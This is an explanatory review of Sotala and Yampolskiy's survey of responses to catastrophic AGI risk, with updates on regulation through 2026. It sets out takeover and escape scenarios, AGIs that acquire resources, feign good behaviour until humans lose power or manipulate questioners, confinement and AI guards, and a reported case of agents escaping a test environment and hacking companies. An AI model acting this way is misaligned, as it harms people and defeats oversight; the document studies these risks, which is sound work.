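# Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk"

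## How the survey came about and the risk it addresses

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, reviews proposals for dealing with the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cause a worldwide catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy define AGI as AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones, whereas "narrow" AI does one kind of thing, such as playing chess. They define a catastrophic risk as a risk of serious worldwide harm with ten million or more deaths, and an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first published the survey as a technical report in 2013, and a revised version appeared in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* in 2015.

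### The authors and MIRI

Sotala had a first degree in cognitive science from the University of Helsinki, where he was working on a master's in computer science. He had previously been a researcher at MIRI. Yampolskiy came from computer security. Danaylov (2013), in *Roman Yampolskiy*, an introduction to a podcast interview, describes him as an assistant professor at the University of Louisville, director of its Cybersecurity Lab and a visiting fellow at MIRI. His research areas at the time included behavioral biometrics, digital forensics and AI.

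MIRI was a small institute in Berkeley, California, funded by private donations. In *Greetings from the Executive Director*, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) traced the institute to a premise from 2000, that creating "Friendly AI", roughly an advanced AI that reliably benefits people, might be an unusually efficient way to do good. It was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it changed the name because of possible confusion with Singularity University and its own shift toward technical research. The survey was one of six research papers MIRI had released in 2013 by mid-July, and most of the others were mathematical work on logic and decision-making.

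### From draft to journal article

Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, put a draft of the survey online for a week of public comment ending on 23 November, almost certainly in 2012, though the post gives no year. They planned to publish it in the sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays that Springer had brought out in 2012. Sotala wrote in the post that the paper comments on proposals "from an SI-ish point of view". SI was the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI two months later. The survey tries to include every major proposal, but it judges them from roughly MIRI's position at the time.

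In July 2013 MIRI (2013) published the text as technical report 2013-2, no longer listing Muehlhauser as an author, and explained that at 60 pages it was too long for a journal. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a blog post about the report, Sotala counts 82 pages (which may include the reference list) and over 250 references.

*Physica Scripta* eventually published the survey as a 33-page "invited comment" with more than 300 references. The journal received the manuscript on 15 April 2014, accepted it on 13 November and put it online on 19 December. The volume is dated 2015, which is why people cite the survey under three different years.

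The report and the later journal article reach the same main verdicts on the proposals and share much of the same underlying picture. The article drops a section on the "simulation argument attack" (the simulation argument is philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for taking seriously the possibility that we live in a computer simulation). Its abstract also defines "catastrophic risk" as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, where the report referred only to a catastrophic risk to humanity. The article still uses supercomputer speeds from November 2012. According to a footnote, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which covers much of the same ground, came out too late to be properly taken into account. The article is therefore best read as a description of the field at about the end of 2012.

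Readers checking the survey's sources also need the *Corrigendum* of May 2015, in which Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) corrected 33 entries in the reference list (numbers 105–115, 133–138, 146–153 and 306–313). These entries are works by Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, four of the writers on whom the survey draws most. The reference numbers in the article's text match the corrected list, so a reader who uses the original list may find a different work by the same person.

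The survey appeared once more in 2017, when Springer reprinted it in *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, which Yampolskiy co-edited. In *Academic Papers*, Sotala lists the reprint as two chapters with "some minor edits", one on the risks and one on the responses. The chapters cite *Superintelligence*. The book belongs to the same Springer series as *Singularity Hypotheses*, the volume to which Sotala and Yampolskiy had meant to send the survey in 2012.

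### How AGIs might come to hold power

Sotala and Yampolskiy grant that the owners of AGIs might use them to seize wealth or political power, but their survey focuses on AGIs that behave in unexpected and harmful ways even when their owners mean well. These AGIs could cause a catastrophe only if they had a great deal of power. The survey makes two separate arguments that they would gain this power, one describing a gradual process and the other a sudden one.

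The gradual one is economic. Firms automate a job once a machine can do it about as well as a person for less money. Narrow AI often needs major changes or a complete redesign for each new task, which limits how far automation can go. An AGI that could learn many kinds of work without such re-engineering would remove that limit. Meanwhile, as narrow AI takes over the tasks it can handle, the remaining tasks that require flexibility become the bottleneck and make up a growing part of the economy, so the reward for building AGI grows too. Eventually it makes economic sense to automate nearly everything.

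AGIs gain power as they take over work. A company would depend on an AGI that ran it as an executive, but also on one that only carried out the countless small tasks the company needs to keep operating. As AGIs make more of the decisions, they become harder to replace, even if they stop being obedient.

The evidence for this part consists of early examples. Automated trading contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" in 2010, and in 2000 the US Congress instructed the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010. Such cases show strong pressure to automate, and machines acting before a supervisor can react. But the conclusion depends on people being unable to take the work back, which these cases don't show. This is still arguably the stronger of the two arguments, since it doesn't require a leap in machine intelligence.

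The argument for a sudden takeover does require a leap in AGI capabilities. Sotala and Yampolskiy use a classification from Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel. In a *capped intelligence* scenario, something holds all AGIs at about the human level. In a *soft takeoff*, AGIs become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to keep intervening. In a *hard takeoff*, an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. (Bugaj and Goertzel had said months or less, but Sotala and Yampolskiy extended this because even a few years might be too short for society to react.) A hard takeoff could happen in three ways, which might reinforce each other.

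Computers may become fast enough for AGI well before anyone works out the software, which would create a **hardware overhang**. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity in the survey range from $10^{14}$ operations per second (Hans Moravec) to $10^{17}$ (Bostrom). In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed $10^{16}$ floating-point operations per second and the five-hundredth fastest $10^{13}$. The two units are not directly comparable, as Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, so the figures support only the loose claim that some machines were already in the brain's range. If the software arrives late, there will be enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies, and each improvement to the software can go out to all of them.

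In a speed explosion, an AGI that thinks at human speed designs faster hardware, moves onto it, and then needs less time to design the next generation. Suppose every generation doubles the speed and takes the same amount of thinking to design. If the first redesign takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and all later redesigns would be finished within four years of the start. In reality, the process would hit physical limits, and before that it could go no faster than factories could produce the hardware. A rapid speed explosion therefore requires most hardware manufacturing to be automated already.

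In an **intelligence explosion**, an AGI works out how to build a qualitatively smarter AGI, which does the same in turn. Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, thinks this is likely because humans have never been able to alter the cognitive algorithms that produce their intelligence, while a mind that could edit itself would be improving the process it uses to make improvements. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an explosion is possible only if there are powerful improvements to find, but they don't try to establish that there are. The engineer J. Storrs Hall doubts that a lone AGI would improve itself this way, because it would do better to specialize and trade. But he thinks a community of AGIs trading with one another could improve together and leave humans behind. Hanson, an economist, thinks AGI might make the economy double in months instead of years, but he regards this as mainly an economic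 transition like the Industrial Revolution.

It isn't clear whether a hard or a soft takeoff would be worse. Yudkowsky fears a hard takeoff because it leaves the least time to correct errors. But a soft takeoff could produce many competing AGIs, and the winners might be those least constrained by goals such as respecting human values. A takeoff could also start soft and turn hard, for example if a hardware breakthrough followed ten years of slow progress.

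### A worked example: "ninety-nine times faster"

Slow progress could also mislead if humans and AGIs developed AI together. As the machines' part got quicker, the human part would become the bottleneck. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that halving the human involvement might at most double the speed of development, but going from 50% to 1% could make it "ninety-nine times faster". They compare the relationship to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a job speeds up when only part of it does.

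The law gives a somewhat different number. Let $s$ be the share of the original work that still needs humans, and let machines do the rest $k$ times as fast as people would. The job that used to take one unit of time now takes $s + (1-s)/k$, so the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

This stays below $1/s$ however large $k$ gets. The limit is 2 with a human share of 50% and 100 with a share of 1%, so going from the first stage to the second makes development at most 50 times as fast. The hundredfold gain applies only when compared with all-human work. That is probably where the ninety-nine comes from, because something 100 times as fast is, strictly speaking, 99 times faster. If machines are only 100 times as fast as people, going from 50% to 1% makes development about 25 times as fast.

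The argument holds despite the slip. Removing the first half of the human work at most doubles the speed, and so does reducing the human share from 2% to 1%. Most of the acceleration comes at the very end, so anyone extrapolating from the early stages would badly underestimate it.

### Why powerful AGIs might do harm

None of this is alarming if the AGIs want what we want. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that they might not, and that an AGI could harm people out of indifference rather than malice. They quote Yudkowsky's phrase "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The concern rests on an argument by Stephen Omohundro and by Bostrom that, whatever an agent is trying to achieve, having more resources and staying in existence will usually help. An AGI that reasons this through would tend to copy itself, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for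 anyone's safety, unless its design stops it. It would also tend to improve itself, even if its designers never meant it to.

Sotala and Yampolskiy use two claims about human values to explain why it is hard to give an AGI good goals. The first, the *complexity of value*, is that what people care about is too intricate to write down simply, and that every moral theory so far would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine carried it out. For example, a machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might rewire people's brains so that they want only what is easy to provide.

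The second claim, Yudkowsky's *fragility of value*, is that leaving out even one value could ruin the outcome. His example is an AGI that gets most things right but omits novelty. It might fill the solar system with minds that repeat one highly satisfying experience forever. If he is right, giving the machine a small core of values might not be enough, even though values have changed a great deal between cultures and generations.

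These claims don't have equal support. For complexity, the survey cites psychological and neuroscientific experiments, including findings that people pursue more than pleasure and are often unaware of their own values. Fragility rests on a thought experiment about an AGI that remakes the world to maximize everything on its list of values. An AGI that did less would presumably be less sensitive to gaps in the list. The survey also sets a fairly modest standard for a "safe" AGI, which is that it respects the basic values nearly all humans would agree on, such as not destroying humanity and not forcibly reprogramming people's brains. Meeting that standard may be easier than capturing everything people care about, though the survey doesn't say how much easier.

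The last step, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call "frequently forgotten", is that it is not enough for some AGIs to be safe. Even if one research group solved the design problem completely, another could build an indifferent AGI the following year. A full answer to the risk therefore also needs a mechanism that makes most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, either safe or unable to do considerable harm. A design for a single machine meets this condition only if that machine can also restrain the others.

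### Three kinds of response

The survey sorts the proposals by where they act.

| Category | Where the response acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal proposals | On society and the people who build AGI | Doing nothing; integrating AGIs into society; regulating research; enhancing human abilities; relinquishment (giving up the research or hardware that could lead to AGI) |
| External constraints | On an AGI from outside | AGI confinement (keeping the AGI in a restricted environment with limited access to the world) |
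| Internal constraints | In the AGI's own design | Oracle AI (an AGI that only answers questions); value learning (an AGI that infers what humans value); human-like architectures; motivational weaknesses (features that make an AGI easier to control) |

The categories are compatible, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that the best course may combine several proposals. A single proposal is unlikely to be enough, given their point about unsafe AGIs built by somebody else.

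### Reception

Sotala described the survey as the first comprehensive one in the field and said he was prouder of it than of any other paper he had written by then. It grew out of an earlier paper of Yampolskiy's, but Sotala noted that he "did the vast majority of it", so any particular verdict in it may not be Yampolskiy's.

Five years after the technical report, Everitt, Lea and Hutter of the Australian National University wrote what amounts to a successor, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). They called the survey "extensive" and added that the field "has grown significantly" since. For newer references, they pointed to six research agendas and problem collections from 2016 or 2017, including one from OpenAI and one from DeepMind that restate the often lofty worries about AGI as concrete problems in machine learning.

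## Proposals for society: from doing nothing to banning AGI

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the societal proposals into five groups, ranging from leaving AGI alone to giving it up, and assess each group.

### Doing nothing

People have given quite different reasons for doing nothing about AGI. Some, including the computing pioneers Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, thought it was remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann added that ethical concern is scarce and shouldn't be directed at unlikely futures. Others expected AGI but saw little danger in it. Blay Whitby pointed out that the most intelligent people have not consistently ended up with the most authority. The physicist David Deutsch argued that superintelligence is impossible because human minds are already universal reasoners. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, thought it might not matter if machines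 destroyed us, since they would be more intelligent than we are.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that anyone who ignores the risk completely must hold at least one of four beliefs with confidence:

1. AGI is a very long way off.
2. AGI would bring no major risk.
3. Researchers can't yet do much useful work on the problem.
4. It wouldn't matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

Sotala and Yampolskiy reject all four beliefs. Experts disagree so widely about when AGI will arrive that expertise doesn't seem to help in predicting it, so nobody should be sure that it is near or that it is far. The second belief conflicts with the arguments about power and human values, and AGIs might not even need to be smarter than people if they could copy themselves and coordinate better. Their answer to the third is that early research might reveal that whole classes of design are unsafe, which is worth knowing before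 anyone has invested heavily in them. Their objection to the fourth is that intelligence isn't the same as value. Bostrom suggests that a civilization of highly intelligent machines might have no consciousness, humor, love or friendship.

Sotala and Yampolskiy compare AGI with asteroid impacts. In many models, civilization-threatening impacts happen at most once per 500,000 years, though some are consistent with one per 100,000 years. Even at that higher rate, the chance of an impact in the next century is only about $100/100{,}000 = 0.1\%$, yet people generally think prevention is worth studying. The chance of AGI within a century seems considerably higher.

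This argument is strong because its threshold is low. If someone thinks each of the first three beliefs is 70% likely to be true, independently of the others, there is still a $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ chance that all three are false, in which case AGI is fairly near, dangerous and open to useful work now. They would need to be 90% sure of each belief to reduce that chance to the asteroid figure of 0.1%. But the comparison only supports studying the problem, not any particular remedy.

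The first belief has become much harder to hold. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year. This is one person's forecast, and the survey's warning about forecasts applies to it, but it is hard to be confident of the opposite. Some people still hold the second belief. *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a leading adviser to President Trump on AI, as saying "I think this is becoming a panic".

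### Integrating AGIs into society

Hanson compares the conflict between humans and AGIs to the one between older and younger generations. Young people could together take the wealth of the retired, but they don't, and he thinks a legal system that both humans and AGIs had an interest in upholding could protect us in the same way. If AGIs respected property and got what they wanted through trade, we wouldn't need to care much about their other goals, and humanity could retire on a small share of the world's wealth. Moravec wanted governments to support people through taxes and to pass laws requiring AGIs to be safe and subservient. The inventor Ray Kurzweil hoped that machines raised within our society would pick up its values, so for now he would work on improving those values.

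People sometimes support the trading argument with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. This implies that a human is worth employing at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. Sotala and Yampolskiy take an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Every horse could have stayed employed at a low enough wage, but that wage wouldn't have paid for its feed.

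The comparison with horses works well against the argument from comparative advantage but less well against Hanson, because horses owned nothing, whereas his retired humans would live off their property. The survey has better replies to Hanson. Much smarter AGIs could talk people out of their property through a series of legal trades, or sell them addictive substances. An AGI with the wrong goals could also behave well for as long as it had to, and once humans had negligible power it might have no reason to keep them around.

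Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that integration could only work if the takeoff were soft and society had AGIs that were already safe, because humans and narrow AI couldn't enforce the law against powerful AGIs for long. They would work on safe design first, since it might also help in a hard takeoff. That seems right if integration is meant to be the only safeguard. The case for integration is stronger when it supplements other safeguards, and the survey cites Anders Sandberg, who thinks legal and economic controls would make other approaches more robust.

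Current policy mostly deals with the owners of AI. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, and that strict liability rules take effect in the European Union on 9 December 2026. Liability works as long as there is a company to sue and a court that can make it pay, but it doesn't address the survey's harder case, in which the AGIs themselves have become too powerful for the courts to control.

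### Regulating research

Yampolskiy had already proposed review boards for AGI, modeled on the boards that oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. They could supervise a project, limit its funding or ban it. Richard Posner, a US judge, wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that created an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed plan was Grant Wilson's international treaty, under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. The treaty would also provide for ethical oversight of researchers and scientific publications.

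Bostrom's "differential technological progress" means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. It is hard to know which are which. For example, better communication networks might give a hostile AGI more machines to break into, or they might be more resilient. Yudkowsky thinks AGI development is dangerous until the theory of safe design is ready, while Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt would start early, when primitive tools and hardware still keep progress slow.

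Somebody would also have to enforce the rules worldwide. Carl Shulman suggested using narrow AI to search surveillance data for secret projects. Machines could serve as treaty inspectors, with full access to a country's secrets but no ability to report anything except violations. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that people would accept mass surveillance solely to reduce AGI risk.

Sotala and Yampolskiy list many other obstacles to regulating AGI. A single uncooperative country might cause a catastrophe, and the advantage of being first could make countries speed up when others hold back. The economist James Miller even imagines that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike. Companies have a similar problem, since each can reason that if it doesn't take a risk, a competitor will. AGI would also be easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. Nobody has a clear definition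 of what to regulate, because there is no sharp line between AGI and narrow AI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are still "generally supportive of regulation", though they don't prefer a particular method. They note that many technologies have come under international regulation, but they support regulating AGI mainly because they think an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible scenarios. They take this position even though they thought AGI regulation unlikely in the near future, since mainstream academics didn't regard AGI as a serious threat.

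### What has happened to regulation

The forecast was right for about a decade. In August 2025 the European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the following month California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") models. US federal legislation has "largely stalled", Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

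Hashim and colleagues describe two federal bills from November 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. They also describe a growing number of calls in Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains its own more powerful successor. A report for California's governor recommends giving the state authority to cap such self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect has promised to work on this with the legislature from January.

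Sotala and Yampolskiy worried that regulation would fail if developers privately thought the fears were overblown, but this obstacle has shrunk a great deal. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison (2026). Signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist. They wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary and were not calling for an immediate one, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

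*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) did call for that in September, and the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The government was now the reluctant party. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but two months later *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summed up the results as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

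The race between companies looks much as the survey described it, and can now be roughly quantified. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the labs, and limits on self-improvement and on the pace of frontier development. The self-improvement limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to investor pressure and the need to keep up with competitors.

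In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI slips out of control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while legally required waits would add up to 360 to 540 days. More than three quarters of the possible delay would then depend on a law that doesn't exist. Competition still allows some voluntary delay, since Anthropic also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

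Legislators can partly avoid defining AGI by counting the computation used to train a model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), a draft bill sets the threshold at $10^{25}$ operations. A machine performing $10^{16}$ operations per second, the survey's figure for the fastest supercomputer of 2012, would have needed about 32 years to reach it. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and Sacks objects that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He also calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it imposes rules big companies can afford but startups can't. The survey warned that lobbying might distort AGI legislation, though that warning applies equally to the bill's opponents.

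Timing may be the hardest problem. Goertzel and Pitt thought regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious to everyone that AGI was possible. They thought AGI could then arrive before countries had finished negotiating. OpenAI provided at least one candidate in July, when it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. International action since then has been modest and falls far short of Wilson's treaty. The United States has taken steps toward an incident hotline with China, and Britain's prime minister has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

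### Enhancing humans

People might try to keep up with AGIs instead of holding them back. Kurzweil imagines brain–computer interfaces, then tiny robots in the brain, and finally uploading, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading the most promising kind of enhancement. An uploaded brain would be easier to study and modify than a biological one, and it could run on faster hardware. If the first uploads were a research team, they might get a lot of thinking done before anyone else caught up, since at a hundred times human speed they would have more than eight years for every calendar month.

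But the technology might not arrive in time. Yudkowsky compares developing it to upgrading a living bird into a passenger plane, which is much harder than learning aerodynamics and building a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

Even if uploads came first, they probably wouldn't stay ahead. Engineers need to be able to modify the AGIs they build, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be easy to modify, and Moravec thought uploads could remain competitive only by becoming very different from humans. Their values might also change, since Hanson expects employers to make many copies of the best workers, which would favor uploads that accept being deleted as long as another copy survives. A sped-up team of uploaded researchers would also have so much power that everyone else would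 need to trust it completely.

For these reasons, uploading might only give people more time to find another solution. The survey concludes that it "might still turn out to be a useful tool", which is rather lukewarm given that the introduction lists merging with machines among the most promising medium-term approaches. Developments so far make uploading look less promising, since AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic and nobody has uploaded a human mind.

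### Giving up the technology

Relinquishment is possibly the oldest proposal. In the nineteenth century the novelist Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines. More recently the computer scientist Bill Joy suggested giving up at least some AGI research, and Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues considered a ban that could be permanent or last until society had worked out how to live with AGIs. Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, although he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought this could work. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which governments could regulate and nobody could build in secret.

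The environmentalist Bill McKibben offered precedents for giving up a technology. China gave up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries have abandoned DDT and CFCs. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably doesn't. James Hughes adds that a ban would just move the research to other countries. He also considers the ban on biological weapons a weak precedent, since no country gave up peaceful biotechnology, and with AGI there would be no clear line between safe and dangerous research.

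Sotala and Yampolskiy don't consider relinquishment "a viable class of proposals". They say nobody has ever permanently relinquished a general, multi-use technology like AGI, and there seem to be no theoretical reasons to expect success in the future.

The first claim is hard to dispute, but that depends heavily on the words "for good". A ban could instead last only until researchers had solved the safety problem, which is one of the options Weng and colleagues considered. If Japan really did without firearms for a century or more, a ban that long would give researchers plenty of time. The second claim is too strong. Branwen's point about chip factories is a theoretical reason to think a ban on hardware could work, and the survey reports it without giving a counterargument. A footnote mentions that Berglas changed his mind, but not why.

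Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict on relinquishment is also inconsistent with their verdict on regulation. The review boards and Wilson's treaty both allow for bans. They support regulation despite its poor prospects because an arms race would be so bad, and the same reasoning would give some support to a temporary ban. Their remaining objection is that relinquishment has the problems of regulation "to a greater extent". That is plausible, since a country that joins a ban gives up more and so has more reason to cheat.

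Chip export controls are a partial test of Branwen's idea. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which is feasible largely because so few companies can make them. But the controls are meant to keep a rival behind, and they don't limit computing at home. Some American politicians want to limit that too. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reported in July that a moratorium on data centers was becoming a mainstream idea among House Democrats. Hughes's objection would apply if only one country adopted a moratorium, because companies could build data centers elsewhere.

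Calls for a ban have become far more common since the survey, and Yampolskiy later came to favor stopping development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures. This ban would be conditional, a case the "for good" argument doesn't cover. The signatures are evidence that many people want such a ban, but they don't show whether governments could agree on it or enforce it, and so far no government has tried.

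Amodei largely agrees with the survey. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be safe. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop anyway. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. This argument about one company's duty could be correct even if a worldwide ban would fail. The survey's verdict on relinquishment concerns only whether such a ban would work, and there is still no successful ban to contradict it.

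## Proposals for the design of AGI: external and internal constraints

Regulation cannot reliably prevent dangerous AGIs, so much depends on the constraints people impose on an AGI from outside or build into its design.

### Confinement and AGI guards

AGI confinement, also called "AI boxing", limits an AGI's access to the outside world. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that an AI has to affect us somehow to be useful, and that some information gets out as soon as we observe it. Confinement is therefore always a compromise between safety and usefulness. For example, an AGI that knew nothing about humans would be safer but could do fewer jobs.

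Sotala and Yampolskiy report a near consensus that external constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones. They recommend confinement as a first line of defense, and they want cheap off-the-shelf software for it because a team that developed AGI unexpectedly might have spent little on security. They are "somewhat cautious" even about this, since taking a few elementary precautions could give a team a false sense of security. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment in July 2026, which suggests that confinement can fail with systems well below superintelligence, though one escape is weak evidence of how often confinement works.

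People would also be guarding machines smarter than themselves, so some writers propose using other AGIs as guards. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, imagined a chain in which each system checks a slightly more capable one, with humans checking the weakest. The chain fails if any link fails, so if each of ten links works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$). Hall and Goertzel preferred a community of roughly equal AGIs that police one another. This could stop a single AGI that went wrong, but it wouldn't help if most of them had the same flaw. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that this isn't really a separate proposal, because it only works if most of the AGIs are already safe.

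### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways a design can go wrong. In a *technical failure*, the AI doesn't work the way its builders think it does. In a *philosophical failure*, the AI works as its builders planned, but they planned the wrong thing.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a roughly similar pair of terms for AI systems that learn. *Goal misspecification* means that people state a goal in a way that allows results they never intended. *Goal misgeneralization* means that the AI learns a goal that produces the right behavior in training and testing but the wrong behavior later. The survey deals mostly with philosophical failures, but builders of current systems have to worry about both kinds.

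### Oracle AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an Oracle AI, which only answers questions, could be safe if it was "just a calculator" with no goals of its own. But an oracle with goals could give biased answers. If it aimed at accuracy, it might slant its answers now to get more computing power and be more accurate later. If it aimed to answer as many questions as possible, it might manipulate people into asking easy ones.

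People might also stop checking the answers. One of the survey's examples is APACHE, a program that gives doctors medical advice. If following its recommendations became standard practice, doctors would find them hard to challenge, and the program would in effect make the decisions.

An oracle's owners would also have reasons to let it act. Trading algorithms make decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one, and the US military wanted operators to supervise its robot weapons instead of ordering each action. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to take over wherever the stakes were high, opponents were active and time was short. They concluded that oracles could be a useful stepping stone but not a solution, since an owner could turn one into an agent fairly easily.

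This has held up very well. Companies gave tools and tasks to chatbots, which had mostly answered questions. In February 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading companies were increasingly focused on agents that plan and act on their own across almost all human tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the growing deployment and capabilities of autonomous agents among the past year's key developments. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic (2026) ran simulations with models from six developers to look for harmful behavior by agents. Programming also turned out to be a major use, so the pressure extended beyond finance and war.

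Bengio and colleagues want to reverse this trend. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training objective wouldn't depend on its effects on the world. To rule out self-fulfilling predictions, it could answer as if it didn't exist or had no influence on events. It could help scientists, or act as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

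That is a serious answer to the problem of biased advice, but it does much less to stop the owners from asking which action would be most likely to make them money and having another program carry it out. The guardrail is probably the more realistic use because it doesn't require everyone to give up agents.

### Fixed ethical rules

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics require a robot not to injure humans or let them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. The laws are too ambiguous to implement, and if they were made precise, they would contradict each other in many situations. Even the first law can conflict with itself, as when a robot surgeon has to injure a patient by cutting in order to keep the patient from coming to harm.

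Classical utilitarianism, which calls for the most happiness and the least suffering, is clearer, but an AGI could again satisfy it by rewiring people's brains, this time to feel only pleasure. Goertzel tried to fix a similar rule, "maximize happiness", by adding growth and then choice. If human values are as complex as the survey argues, it is hard to say how many more additions the rule would need.

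### Value learning

Value learning makes the AGI find out what people want. In the version by Daniel Dewey, a researcher on AI risk, the AGI starts with many candidate *utility functions*, each of which assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is. The AGI also has a probability for each candidate, which is how likely that function is to be the one that matches human preferences. To score an action $a$, it multiplies the action's value under each function $U_i$ by the probability of that function, and adds up the results:

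$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid \text{evidence})\, U_i(a)$$

It then takes the action with the highest score and updates the probabilities as it learns more.

Suppose an AGI can delete someone's old files (action A) or compress them (action B). A is worth 10 if the owner wants the space and −50 if the owner treasures the files, while B is worth 4 either way. The AGI assigns a 70% probability to the owner wanting the space.

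| Probabilities | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-50) = -8$ | 4 | B |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-50) = 7$ | 4 | A |

At first the AGI compresses the files, even though there is a 70% chance that the owner wants them deleted, because wrongly deleting them would do so much harm. Deleting has the higher expected value only once the AGI is more than 90% sure the owner wants this. The AGI also has a reason to ask. If the owner would answer truthfully, it could delete the files if the owner wants that and compress them otherwise, for an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2$. The AGI doesn't need a separate rule telling it to be careful or consult people.

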